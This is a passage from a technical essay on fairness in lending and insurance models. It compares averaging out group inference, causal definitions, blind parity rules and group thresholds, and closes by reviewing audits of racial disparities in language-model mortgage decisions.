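In Case 1, the inference adds 0.06 to every score in North and subtracts 0.06 from every score in South. Without it, everyone scores 0.80, the threshold at which a loan breaks even on average, so the lender's profit falls from 150 units to zero whether it approves everybody or nobody.

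Lindholm and colleagues show the same thing for an invented health insurer, using smoking, an input that predicts claims even among people of the same sex. Women in their data have more claims than men, and 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. A blind model predicts a claim rate of 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. Averaging over the sexes changes these rates to 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent extra risk from smoking came from the difference between women and men. If most smokers had been men, the blind model would have understated the risk of smoking, and averaging would have raised the price for smokers.

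Lindholm and colleagues describe an earlier procedure, from Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), as essentially the same as their own. In a linear regression, the procedure fits the model with A and then gives everyone the population average of A. Zhu's *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (2024) arrives at a similar rule from economics and calls it "mistaken identity", because the decision maker must act as if all applicants had the same, possibly blended, group identity. In Zhu's model, this rule benefits the group that suffers discrimination in every unfair equilibrium, meaning a stable but unfair pattern of beliefs and behaviour.

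That benefit doesn't carry over to every real setting. Women often default less than men with similar files. When an input such as occupation suggests an applicant's sex, a blind score partly reflects women's lower risk, and averaging removes that advantage. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their correction neither reflects historical injustice nor tries to repair it. They also use "indirect discrimination" narrowly, to mean the inference itself, and don't claim that this matches the legal meaning, so "discrimination-free" is a rather broad name for what the formula does.

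### A price that fails three group criteria

Removing the inference does not produce equal results for the groups, as Case 2 shows. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. An insurer has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and A is a number, like age. All three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The two inputs are independent, but X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with A, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with A. A customer's claims Y have mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂².

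The best price is X₁, whether or not the insurer knows A, because A adds nothing once the inputs are known. There is no inference to remove, and the averaged price is also X₁. Yet this price violates three common criteria:

- Demographic parity fails because X₁ correlates with A, so prices do too.
- Equalized odds fails because prices still vary with A among customers with the same claims.
- Predictive parity requires customers with the same price to have the same distribution of claims whatever their A. It fails because X₂ affects how widely claims vary, the price ignores X₂, and A reveals it.

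The third failure is less serious than it looks. Customers who pay the same price have the same average claims at every value of A, and only the spread differs. When the outcome is yes or no, as with repayment, the average determines the whole distribution, so a score with nothing to infer is calibrated within groups, as in Case 2. The other two failures would remain even with a yes-or-no outcome.

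Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the group criteria rule out many reasonable prices. They also object that the criteria would treat competing insurers differently. If X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with A among one insurer's customers and zero among another's, only the second insurer could price by X₁ under demographic parity. They write that the first could only charge everyone the same price.

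This last step is wrong. The combination X₁ − X₂/9 is independent of A because the correlations cancel (0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0), and a price based on it would keep about 99% of the variation in expected claims. Demographic parity would therefore reduce this insurer's accuracy very little. But the insurer would achieve parity by using X₂ as a proxy for A. It would adjust people's prices by X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims, purely because X₂ is correlated with A.

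Supporters of group criteria can accept the example and still reject the conclusion. X₁ may correlate with A because of past exclusion, and a price without inference still passes on the full effects of that exclusion. In Case 2, group b's approval rate is 20% both before and after the correction, and only a rule that forces approval rates closer together would change that. Averaging addresses an applicant's complaint about being scored by group, but not the complaint that the group gets fewer loans.

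### Choosing the weights

The lender in Case 1 has to choose P* carefully. If it weighted group a at 60%, everyone would score 0.82 and get a loan, but at 40%, everyone would score 0.78 and be refused. Neither set of weights involves any inference, so both satisfy the definition. Population shares are a natural default, though the lender must still decide whether the population is its applicants, its customers or the whole country.

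Averaging can also leave insurers with prices that do not add up to the total cost of claims. In the smoking example, the averaged prices cover 110.77 of 112 expected claims. Lindholm and colleagues suggest adding the same amount to every price, raising all prices by the same percentage, or changing the weights. Raising the weight on women from their actual share of 44.8% to 48.3% closes the gap. The problem does not arise if the group difference is the same at every x, as in both of the lender's cases.

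### Combinations that hardly occur

The designer also needs an estimate of r(x, a) for every combination of inputs and group that gets any weight. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records where people studied, including at a girls' college. No man has a degree from that college, so the insurer has no data on claims by men with that input. The insurer could put all the weight on women, but that fails if the records also include a boys' college. It could instead drop the input, or assume that women's and men's claims differ by the same percentage whatever college they attended, which nobody could check.

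Real data contain many input values that almost never occur in one of the groups. In the Adult census data, only one woman has the value "husband", so the average for husbands would depend partly on her income. Averaging is therefore least reliable for the inputs that best reveal the group. In the lender example, each district has 100 members of its smaller group, which is enough for a reliable average. With forty inputs, a flexible model's predictions for most combinations would be guesses, and their errors would affect everyone's score.

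### Fitting the model without full records of A

A blind model needs no data on A, but the averaged score requires it, at least in training. Lindholm and colleagues describe a way to train with incomplete records in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022). Their neural network takes only X as input and produces a separate price for each group. It also learns to predict the group, which lets it use records where A is missing. On synthetic data, it did far better than a network trained only on the complete records, especially when most records lacked A.

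In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhang, Liu and Shi consider an insurer that never sees A. A trusted third party holds a deliberately noisy version of A, in which each person's recorded group is correct with probability π, so nobody can be sure of any individual's group. The insurer sends the third party the outcomes and its other inputs, usually transformed, and gets back a fitted model.

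Using the noisy labels as if they were true would leave much of the inference in place. Suppose π is 0.9 in Case 1. In North, 370 people have the label a, of whom 10 really belong to group b, and 130 have the label b, of whom 40 belong to group a. The labelled groups repay at 89.5% and 76.2% instead of 90% and 70%. Averaging these two rates gives North a score of 0.828, and the same calculation gives South 0.772. The difference between the districts shrinks from 0.12 to 0.056, whereas with the true labels it would be zero.

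A third party that knows π can work backwards. Of the repayers in North, 331 have the label a and 99 have the label b. If Rₐ and R_b are the true numbers of repayers in each group, then

0.9Rₐ + 0.1R_b = 331 and 0.1Rₐ + 0.9R_b = 99.

The solution, 360 and 70, is correct. Zhang and colleagues build this kind of inversion into the training objective so that it also works for models with many inputs.

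The inversion divides by 2π − 1, so sampling errors grow quickly as π approaches 0.5, where the labels are no better than random guesses. In a simulation with 5,000 policyholders, lowering π from 0.9 to 0.8 did fairly little harm to the estimates, but lowering it to 0.7 did much more.

If π is unknown, the third party can estimate it by checking how often the group labels are right for people whose other inputs make their group certain. In the Adult data, for example, being a husband makes a person's sex almost certain. Zhang and colleagues tried this method on 1,338 American health insurance records, and their estimate of π was too low at all three noise levels. Underestimating π does more damage than overestimating it.

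The method also assumes that label errors are unrelated to a person's inputs or outcome. A random number generator can produce errors that are guaranteed to meet this assumption, but BISG can't because its errors depend on where people live. A lender with only BISG labels would need a different correction.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Recorded outcomes can be inaccurate, just as group labels can. If loan officers wrongly record some of group b's repaid loans as defaults, group membership will predict *recorded* repayment among people with the same inputs, even if it doesn't predict actual repayment. Inferring the group can then improve a blind model's predictions of recorded repayment.

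In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much proxy strength matters with and without such errors. They measured proxy strength by the AUC of a model that predicts A from the other inputs. They then changed some favourable outcomes to unfavourable in the disadvantaged group's training records, trained ordinary models, and tested them on unaltered records. The table shows the gap in equal opportunity for the datasets with the strongest and weakest proxies.

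| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting A | Gap, no outcomes changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime rates, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment (census data), ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

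Without added errors, proxy strength predicts the gap poorly. Sex can be inferred almost perfectly from the X-rays, yet the gap is 0.01, while race can be inferred much less accurately from the COMPAS data and the gap is 0.17. With added errors, strong proxies make a large difference. In the employment data, the group whose records the researchers altered can't easily be inferred, so the model becomes less likely to correctly predict good outcomes in either group. In the X-ray data, that group can be inferred, and nearly all of the harm falls on women.

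When Ceccon and colleagues also removed the inputs most closely related to A one at a time, the changed outcomes had less effect on the gap. They offer their measures of proxies, outcome errors and group size as a "data bias profile" that a team could draw up before training. This seems useful, but the unaltered records may not be accurate. COMPAS outcomes partly reflect whom the police arrest, and no test on the same records can detect that.

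The averaging correction only partly helps with biased outcomes. Suppose that in Case 2 a fifth of group b's repaid loans are wrongly recorded as defaults. Group b's recorded repayment rates are then 72% in North and 56% in South. The blind scores are 0.864 in North, which is 4% too low, and 0.588 in South, which is 16% too low. The averaged scores are 0.81 and 0.63, both 10% too low. Averaging spreads the error evenly instead of concentrating it where group b lives, but only better records can remove the error.

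### Causal definitions

The averaging formula doesn't account for why group b lives mostly in South, which is the kind of question causal definitions start with. The designer draws a graph with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences, then decides which paths from A to the prediction are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), by Kilbertus and colleagues, offers two ways to make that decision.

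The stricter definition uses *resolving variables*, which are variables that A influences in a way the designer accepts. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if A influences it along any path that does not go through a resolving variable. The more lenient definition uses *proxies*, which in this framework are variables that A influences and that the designer does not accept as a basis for decisions. A prediction shows proxy discrimination if A influences it through a proxy, and all other paths are allowed. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives playing Candy Crush as an example of a proxy, when a model uses it only to approximate a person's sex. According to the review, the second definition is easier to work with because the designer only has to look for paths through proxies.

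Assume that group membership influences where applicants live. The blind lender decides by district alone, so the verdict depends on how the designer labels district. If the designer labels it a proxy, the lender commits proxy discrimination in both Case 1 and Case 2. If the designer labels it a resolving variable, neither case shows unresolved discrimination. The repayment data affect the verdict only if the designer consults them before choosing the label.

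These definitions also show why a blind model can be harder to correct than an aware one. In the paper's linear example, E is a resolving variable, X is another input, and R is the score:

E = α_E·A + noise

X = α_X·A + β·E + noise

R = λ_E·E + λ_X·X

Let E be income, which the lender accepts as a basis for decisions, and let X be a credit rating. The rating depends on income but is also lower for group b at the same income. The part of A's influence that doesn't go through income is λ_X·α_X. A blind model can only remove it by setting λ_X to zero, which means ignoring the credit rating, including its information about income. An aware model can keep the rating and cancel this influence by adding a term λ_A·A with λ_A = −λ_X·α_X, but the score then violates treatment parity. For example, if group b's ratings are 20 points too low and each point adds 0.001 to the score, the aware model adds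 0.02 for members of group b.

Kilbertus treats proxies similarly, keeping the proxy in the model as a separate input to cancel its influence on the other inputs. Deleting the proxy would leave that influence in place, with no way to cancel it.

Under counterfactual fairness, the criterion from Kusner and colleagues, everything that A influences has to change along with A, so the criterion does not sort variables into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The lender therefore needs a view on where each applicant would have lived had they belonged to the other group. Suppose, consistent with the numbers in the example, that 20% of people would live in North whatever their group, 20% would live in South whatever their group, and 60% would live where most of their group lives. Three-quarters of group b's members in South would then have lived in North, and got a loan, had they belonged to group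 a, so the blind lender fails the criterion in both cases. The simplest way to meet it is to use only inputs that A does not influence. The lender has none, so it would have to give everyone a score of 0.80, and in Case 2 it would lose its whole profit of 250 units.

Suppose instead that group membership does not influence where people live. Perhaps the town where an applicant's grandparents settled determined both the applicant's group and district. Changing only the applicant's group would then not change the district, and the blind lender would satisfy counterfactual fairness in both cases. The two causal explanations fit the same 1,000 applicants equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the lender's data which one is correct.

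### Disputes about the graph

The standard objection to causal definitions of fairness is that whether a classifier counts as fair depends on a causal graph that people dispute, and the data can't settle the dispute. Lindholm and colleagues note that motor insurers typically use more than 50 variables, which makes a graph hard to draw and harder to validate.

They do not use a causal graph, because the averaging formula requires only the repayment rates and the weights. If A influences X, both influence Y and there are no hidden common causes, the averaged score also has a causal meaning. With population shares as weights, it is the repayment rate that would result from moving randomly chosen applicants into district x. In Case 1 the move would not change repayment, so both districts score 0.80. In Case 2 people would repay more often in North, provided that the district itself is the cause.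 If wealth instead determines both where people live and whether they repay, moving poor applicants to North would not make them more likely to repay, but North's averaged score would still be 0.90. The formula would still remove the inference about group membership, but the score could no longer be read as the effect of moving people.

Defenders of causal definitions can reply that people disagree about these matters anyway, and drawing a graph at least requires them to specify where they disagree. Two reviewers of the lender can argue about a single arrow, from group to district, and look for evidence in housing records instead of loan files. A team can also check its model against every graph its members find plausible, and stop arguing if the verdict is the same for all of them. This is a good reply for models with a handful of inputs, but few teams could draw all the plausible graphs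 for a model with 50, so averaging or deletion is probably more realistic there.

### Deleting the input instead

If the lender deletes the district, everyone scores 0.80 in both cases. Averaging gives the same result in Case 1 but not in Case 2, where deletion eliminates the 0.12 gap between the groups along with everything the lender knew about repayment.

When a model has more inputs, deleting one may not even remove the inference. Suppose the lender in Case 1 also records the branch where each person applied. Once the lender deletes the district, the model will give more weight to the branch, which is the best remaining clue to the group. The lender could then delete the branch, and whatever takes its place, but each deletion may discard useful information. Pope and Sydnor report that their method removes proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model without the contested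 variables. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* tests two such corrections on pretrial data from New York City and points out that they work even when every input correlates with race. In that case, strict deletion would leave no inputs.

Deletion does have practical advantages. It requires no data on A and no choice of weights, an outsider can easily verify it, and it works for the girls' college. Someone who regards the district as a proxy because of past segregation may also prefer deletion, since averaging leaves the district's influence in Case 2 unchanged.

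Deleting an input that indicates group membership reduces accuracy more when the input also helps predict the outcome directly. Lindholm and colleagues contrast native language with diabetes. Native language indicates race in some places but has little direct bearing on claims, so an insurer could delete it and lose almost no accuracy. Diabetes is more common in some ethnic groups but also raises health costs directly, so an insurer that deleted it would lose one of its better predictors. Averaging is the better choice for diabetes, as long as the insurer can get the data on A.

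## Equalizing decisions between groups with and without the attribute

Averaging scores over the groups leaves approval rates in Case 2 of the lender example at 80% for group a and 20% for group b. A lender that wants equal rates has to adjust its decisions specifically to equalize them. It will also want to lose as little accuracy as possible, and the minimum loss depends on whether it can use group membership to make decisions.

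### Five hundred loans

Suppose the lender has money for 500 loans. In Case 2, 90% of applicants in North and 70% in South would repay, regardless of group. The lender does best by lending to everyone in North, and 450 loans are repaid. Demographic parity would instead require 250 loans for each group.

A lender that knows each applicant's group can approve the 250 highest-scoring applicants in each group. Group a has 400 members in North, all with the same score, so the lender draws 250 of them by lottery, and 225 repay. Group b has only 100 members in North. The lender approves them all and draws another 150 from the 400 in South, which gives 90 + 105 = 195 repaid loans. Across both groups, 420 loans are repaid.

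A lender that knows only the district can choose an approval rate for North, p_N, and one for South, p_S. The approval rates of the two groups are then

group a: 0.8p_N + 0.2p_S

group b: 0.2p_N + 0.8p_S.

The difference is 0.6(p_N − p_S), which is zero only if the two districts have the same approval rate. Parity therefore forces the blind lender to ignore the district, even though the district is the only information it has and predicts repayment. The lender has to make 500 loans at random, and 400 are repaid.

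| Repaid loans out of 500 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No parity, group and district known | 450 | 450 |
| No parity, only district known | 430 | 450 |
| Parity, group and district known | 400 | 420 |
| Parity, only district known | 400 | 400 |

At the lender's prices, parity cuts the profit in Case 2 from 250 units to 100 if the lender knows the group and to zero if it doesn't. In Case 1, knowing the group doesn't help under parity, because all members of a group are equally likely to repay and the lender has no basis for choosing among them. The attribute is useful under parity only if the other inputs can rank people within a group by how likely they are to repay.

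Equal opportunity gives almost the same result in Case 2. The lender that knows the group makes 251 loans to group a and 249 to group b, and about 420 are repaid. The blind lender must again treat both districts alike.

### The two rules in symbols

Song and colleagues set out the best rules for both settings, which go back to work by Menon and Williamson in 2018. Let t be the ordinary threshold, and let group a be the one with the higher approval rate. For demographic parity, the blind rule approves an applicant if

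r(x) > t + λ · [P(A = a | X = x) − P(A = a)].

λ is the weight the lender gives to the gap between the groups. At λ = 0 the rule is the ordinary one, and the lender raises λ until the gap is small enough. The bracket compares the applicant's chance of belonging to group a with that group's share of the population. Approving someone who probably belongs to group a widens the gap, so that person needs a higher score.

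If the lender knows the group, the estimated probability becomes 1 or 0, and the rule approves

members of group a if r(x, a) > t + λ · [1 − P(A = a)]

members of group b if r(x, b) > t − λ · P(A = a).

Neither right-hand side depends on x, so each group has a single threshold, and the highest-scoring people within a group are always selected first.

In Case 2, with t = 0.80, the aware lender needs λ = 0.2, which gives thresholds of 0.90 for group a and 0.70 for group b. The blind lender needs λ = 1/3, which gives thresholds of 0.80 + (0.8 − 0.5)/3 = 0.90 in North and 0.80 + (0.2 − 0.5)/3 = 0.70 in South. Every applicant is then exactly at the threshold, so the lender has to decide by lottery. With a slightly lower λ, it would approve everyone in North and nobody in South, and with a slightly higher λ, the reverse.

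The blind rule uses the inputs both to predict repayment and to measure how much an applicant resembles members of group a. Two people who are equally likely to repay can therefore face different thresholds because one has an address or work history typical of the other group. An input unrelated to repayment can decide who gets a loan if it helps predict group membership.

For equal opportunity, only the people who would repay matter, so the blind rule uses the group probabilities among them:

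r(x) > t + λ · [r(x) / P(Y = 1)] · [P(A = a | X = x, Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 1)].

When A is known, the probability of belonging to group a is again 1 or 0. The score now appears on both sides, but solving for it still gives one threshold per group.

### The case against blind parity

Lipton and colleagues gave the first full argument against pursuing parity with a blind model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved in 2017 that separate thresholds for each group are the most accurate way to reach exact parity. Lipton and colleagues extended this to partial parity, such as requiring one group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other's. They then proved that a blind model is never more accurate than the best group thresholds that approve the same share of each group. Unless some scores tie, the two are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

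The theorem holds because, for a given number of approvals in a group, the thresholds select the people with the highest scores, and any other selection of the same size replaces some of them with lower-scoring people. The theorem assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities, which nobody does, but it applies to every blind method.

A simulation of hiring illustrates this loss. The researchers generated 2,000 people, half of them women. Women averaged 5 years of work experience and men 11. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and the chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a blind model with a published method that limits the gap between women and men.

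The model hired women at 105% of the rate for men by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although they would have been hired under the old practice, and it hired several long-haired men with too little experience. Hair length is a deliberately silly input, but the blind formula requires the model to use it this way.

The same thing happened with the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Faculty had admitted women and men at rates within 1% of each other, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They trained models on half of the altered records and tested them on the rest.

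The inputs, such as country of origin, test scores and areas of interest, revealed gender only slightly (an AUC of 0.59). The blind method still changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, including those of 5 women. All five had features more typical of men. Many of the students who gained were men whose features were more typical of women.

Without any correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method raised this to 77.6%, and group thresholds with the same accuracy raised it to 78.3%, a trivial difference. More importantly, the blind method could not raise it any further, while group thresholds reached about 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy.

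Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

| Prediction and protected group | No correction | Blind method | Group thresholds, same accuracy as blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing, married people | 82% | 102% | 100% |
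| Credit card default, women | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving, married people | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving, married people | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Blindness probably doesn't have to hurt performance as much as these figures suggest. The blind method relied on an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy, and on the credit data it worsened both accuracy and parity. A better test would use the best blind rule, which researchers have since worked out in more detail.

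Another practical advantage of group thresholds is that a lender can find them without retraining its model. The lender starts from its ordinary decisions and reverses those that close the gap between groups most for each unit of accuracy lost. These are refusals of the highest-scoring applicants in the disadvantaged group and approvals of the lowest-scoring applicants in the other group. The lender can also guarantee that no member of the disadvantaged group will lose an approval, and the best rule will still consist of group thresholds. The scores don't change, so 0.80 still means an 80% chance of repayment, whereas scores are hard to interpret after a blind method has altered the model in training.

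### Rankings within groups

The outcome for the short-haired women with long careers is not limited to one method. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove that a blind score with demographic parity cannot keep the original ranking within each group if the original score violates parity and nobody's inputs can rule out either group.

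If a blind score kept the order in both groups, it would be a relabelling of the old score, and the relabelling would be the same for everyone because the same inputs occur in both groups. If the blind score also had the same distribution in both groups, reversing the relabelling would show that the old score did too, which contradicts the first condition.

In Case 2, the blind lender's lottery removes the ranking. A member of group b in North has a 90% chance of repaying but is no more likely to get a loan than a member of group b in South, who has a 70% chance. The lender that can see group membership approves all of group b in North first.

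When a lender using group thresholds tightens its standards, it approves only people it would have approved before. Divol and Gaucher show that this need not hold for the best blind rule that satisfies parity. Under that rule, a lender may approve someone it would have refused when its standards were looser, which would be difficult to explain to an applicant or a regulator.

### Several attributes and several outcomes

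Lenders rarely care about just one protected attribute. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, distinguish parity for each attribute separately from parity for every combination of attributes. Parity for each attribute does not guarantee parity for every combination. For example, if a bank has four equally large groups of applicants and approves 60% of white men and of black women, but 40% of white women and of black men, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, yet the rate for black men is 20 percentage points lower than for white men.

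To equalize the combinations, the bank treats each one as a group of its own. For demographic parity, the best blind rule then approves an applicant if

r(x) > t + Σ λ_m · [P(A = m | X = x) / P(A = m) − 1], where the sum is over all groups m.

Each group m has its own weight λ_m, which can be negative. The ratio in the bracket is 3 for someone who, given their inputs, is three times as likely as the average applicant to belong to group m. If the lender knows the group, the rule again reduces to one threshold per group.

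A team can also use the formula to build the rule. The team estimates repayment with one model and group membership with another, then searches for weights that bring the gaps within its tolerance. Group membership is harder to estimate because combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, some of which will be small. When Yang and colleagues tested their methods on the Adult and COMPAS data, the disadvantage of blind rules was larger on COMPAS. They think this is probably because COMPAS has fewer records from which to estimate the probabilities.

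*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the blind rule to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as approving a loan, refusing it or sending it to a loan officer. Each outcome gets its own adjusted score, built from the same ratios, and the rule chooses the outcome with the highest score. The proof also covers data in which many people have identical scores, which earlier proofs usually excluded. In the lender's two districts, which are an example of such data, the best rule includes a lottery among tied outcomes.

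### One formula for both settings

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) treats both settings together, for two groups and numerical predictions such as grades. The aware rule is the special case in which A is one of the inputs. A noisy record of A, such as a guess from surnames, is treated like any other input and puts the lender between the two settings.

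Their paper also covers partial parity, and shows that who bears the remaining gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose two equally large groups have different predicted salaries, and the people in the middle of each are at $60,000 and $40,000. Full parity would give both $50,000. One measure, based on the squared distance between the groups' predictions, moves everyone part of the way, for example to $55,000 and $45,000. Another counts only how many predictions fail to match. It gives both people $50,000 if the original difference is below some cut-off, and otherwise leaves them at $60,000 and $40,000. A team that picks the second measure for convenience will leave the largest differences unchanged, probably without noticing.

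### Guessing the group

If a lender without A guesses each applicant's group and applies the aware rule to the guesses, it usually fails to produce parity. In Case 2, the aware rule approves 62.5% of group a in North and 37.5% of group b in South. A lender that guesses "a" for everyone in North and "b" for everyone in South would apply those rates to whole districts. It would approve 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 57.5% of group a and 42.5% of group b. The lender would believe it had achieved parity, but a gap of 15 points would remain.

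Generali Lince and colleagues prove the general point with two counterexamples. In one, a single input x predicts the outcome exactly and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group a and between 0.5 and 1 in group b. The groups are equally large. The best guess of the group is "a" when x is below 0.5 and "b" when it is above, so the guess is wrong for the upper half of group a. The aware rule adjusts predictions differently for each group. With the true groups, half of each group gets an adjusted prediction above 0.625. With guessed groups, half of group b still gets one above 0.625, but only a quarter of group a does, because the rule applies group b's formula to the upper half of group a.

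Equalizing results between the guessed groups can also leave the true groups unequal. It would happen to work for the lender, because equal approval rates in the two districts also mean equal rates for the groups. But in the paper's other counterexample, the guessed groups receive identical distributions of predictions, while 40% of one true group and 60% of the other are in the lower half. The errors don't cancel out because the members of the first group whom the guess misclassifies all have high values of the input.

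The blind formula keeps the probability instead of turning it into a guess, which solves the problem if the probability is accurate. In tests on 20,649 law students and 1,994 American communities, it came close to the results of methods that knew the group. Guessing did worse, particularly on the communities data. These results suggest that the large losses in the earlier experiments came partly from the method used.

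### Is a blind rule still worth having?

Defenders of blind rules can say that these rules formally hold everyone to the same standard. In Case 2, the aware lender refuses 150 members of group a in North, who have a 90% chance of repaying, and lends to 150 members of group b in South, who have a 70% chance. Of two neighbours in North with identical files, one in group a has a 62.5% chance of a loan and one in group b has a 100% chance. The blind lottery refuses more members of group a in North (200), but none of them has a neighbour with the same file who faced better odds.

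Lipton and colleagues accept that some people will see group thresholds as inherently discriminatory. Divol and Gaucher point out that the law may prohibit direct use of the attribute, or the attribute may be unavailable at decision time. In either case, a lender can't use group thresholds, even though they are more accurate.

The usual objection is that the standard is only nominally equal, because the best rule that doesn't use the protected attribute sets each applicant's threshold from an estimate of their group. Unless the inputs reveal group membership completely, the rule assigns some people to the wrong group and disadvantages them as a result.

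It also gives the lender a reason to collect proxies, as Lipton and colleagues warn. Suppose the blind lender in Case 2 starts recording which newspaper applicants read. The newspaper has no bearing on repayment, but in each district 90% of each group reads that group's usual paper. With parity and 500 loans, the best blind rule now makes these decisions:

| Applicants | Number | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
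| North, group b's paper | 130 | 100% |
| North, group a's paper | 370 | 57% |
| South, group b's paper | 370 | 43% |
| South, group a's paper | 130 | 0% |

Repaid loans rise from 400 to 418, almost as many as if the lender knew each applicant's group, and profit rises from zero to about 91 units. Both gains come from using a fact that the lender knows is irrelevant to repayment. But the 40 members of group b in South who read the other group's paper lose any chance of a loan because of a policy meant to achieve parity for group b.

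A team could guard against this by admitting an input only if it improves the prediction of Y before any parity correction. This rule would exclude newspapers and hair length, but not inputs that both predict Y and indicate the group, such as an applicant's field of study.

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) return to the computer science admissions example to show how such an input can do harm. A blind rule that must admit more women will favour applicants in subfields that women already choose, such as human-computer interaction, and penalize applicants in mostly male subfields, such as machine learning. Women who apply to work on machine learning are then less likely to be admitted, although their subfield needs them most. Applicants who learn how the rule works will have a reason to stay in fields where their sex is already well represented,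 so the correction may strengthen the stereotype behind the gap.

This is a strong objection to blind parity, and group thresholds largely avoid it because they don't require guessing who is a woman. But Fazelpour and Lipton raise another objection that applies to both rules. In American higher education, the gap between white and East Asian students and the gap between white and black students both violate demographic parity. The first appears to favour Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while the second is a result of discrimination. A formula that targets only approval rates would correct both gaps in the same way. Before choosing between group thresholds and a blind rule, a team needs to know why the gap exists and whether the team is responsible for closing it.

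If a team decides to equalize decisions between groups and may use the attribute, group thresholds are the better choice. They reduce accuracy less, keep the ranking within each group, and are easy for anyone to understand. If the team may not use the attribute, the best blind rule is a reasonable substitute when there are few inputs and each has a clear connection to the outcome. The team should still use recorded group data from an audit sample to count how many members of the disadvantaged group lose an approval because of the correction. In the admissions test, five women did, which the overall admission rate for women would not have shown.

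## Language models: group membership stated or implied in text

A blind rule is easiest to defend when it has a few inputs, each clearly connected to the outcome, whereas free text contains many inputs, few of them with such a clear connection. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives, can read a loan application or a résumé and answer "approve" or "deny". The applicant's name, dialect, school and neighbourhood can all imply group membership, and some applicants state a protected attribute themselves, for instance by mentioning that they are a single mother. Because this information is spread through the text and not held in a column that can be deleted, a lender that accepts free text can't guarantee that its model is attribute-blind.

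In the lender example, the blind model scores South lower because people there repaid less often. Most general-purpose language models were not trained on the lender's records. If "I live in South" changes such a model's answer, the effect comes from its training text or from the rest of the lender's prompt. Refitting the model with and without A was the way to tell Case 1 from Case 2, but the auditor can't refit a language model like this and usually has to change the prompt and compare the answers.

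### Stating the attribute or hinting at it

Some auditors state the attribute in the prompt, with a line such as "Race: Black", and change only that line, as in the attribute-change check for tabular models. Others leave the attribute out and vary a cue, usually the applicant's name, as economists had already done by sending employers résumés that differed only in the name. A cue is more realistic because few lenders would write race into a prompt, but a name can also suggest social class, so it is harder to tell whether the model responded to race or class.

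Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested the effect of stated and implied race on mortgage decisions. They took 1,000 real American applications, made three versions of each with different invented credit scores, and labelled the applicant in each version once as black and once as white. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments they replaced the label with a name or a city. Slides from the same project, under the same title (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026), report the racial gaps for all three signals.

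| Signal of race | Approval rate, black minus white | Interest rate, black minus white |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Applicant's name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City with a high or low share of black residents | −0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 points |

The gap for stated race was widest, at 13.3 points, among applicants with the lowest credit score. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

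A name changed approvals only about 15% as much as the label did, perhaps because models often fail to connect names with race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race. It answered "black" for 99% of users described as black in the prompt, but for only 9% to 36% of users with typically black names, depending on the list of names.

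In credit and medicine, giving a model the protected attribute sometimes corrected a real error in its scores, but Bowen and colleagues found no sign of this when they gave GPT-4 Turbo a borrower's race. The model recommended similar interest rates for black and white borrowers when the prompt omitted race, after the researchers adjusted for credit score, debts and loan size. When the prompt included race, it recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for black borrowers. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans with known outcomes, the two groups fell behind on payments about equally often. That sample is too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in late payment, but nothing in it justifies the higher interest rate.

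### Mortgage applications with the neighbourhood's racial make-up

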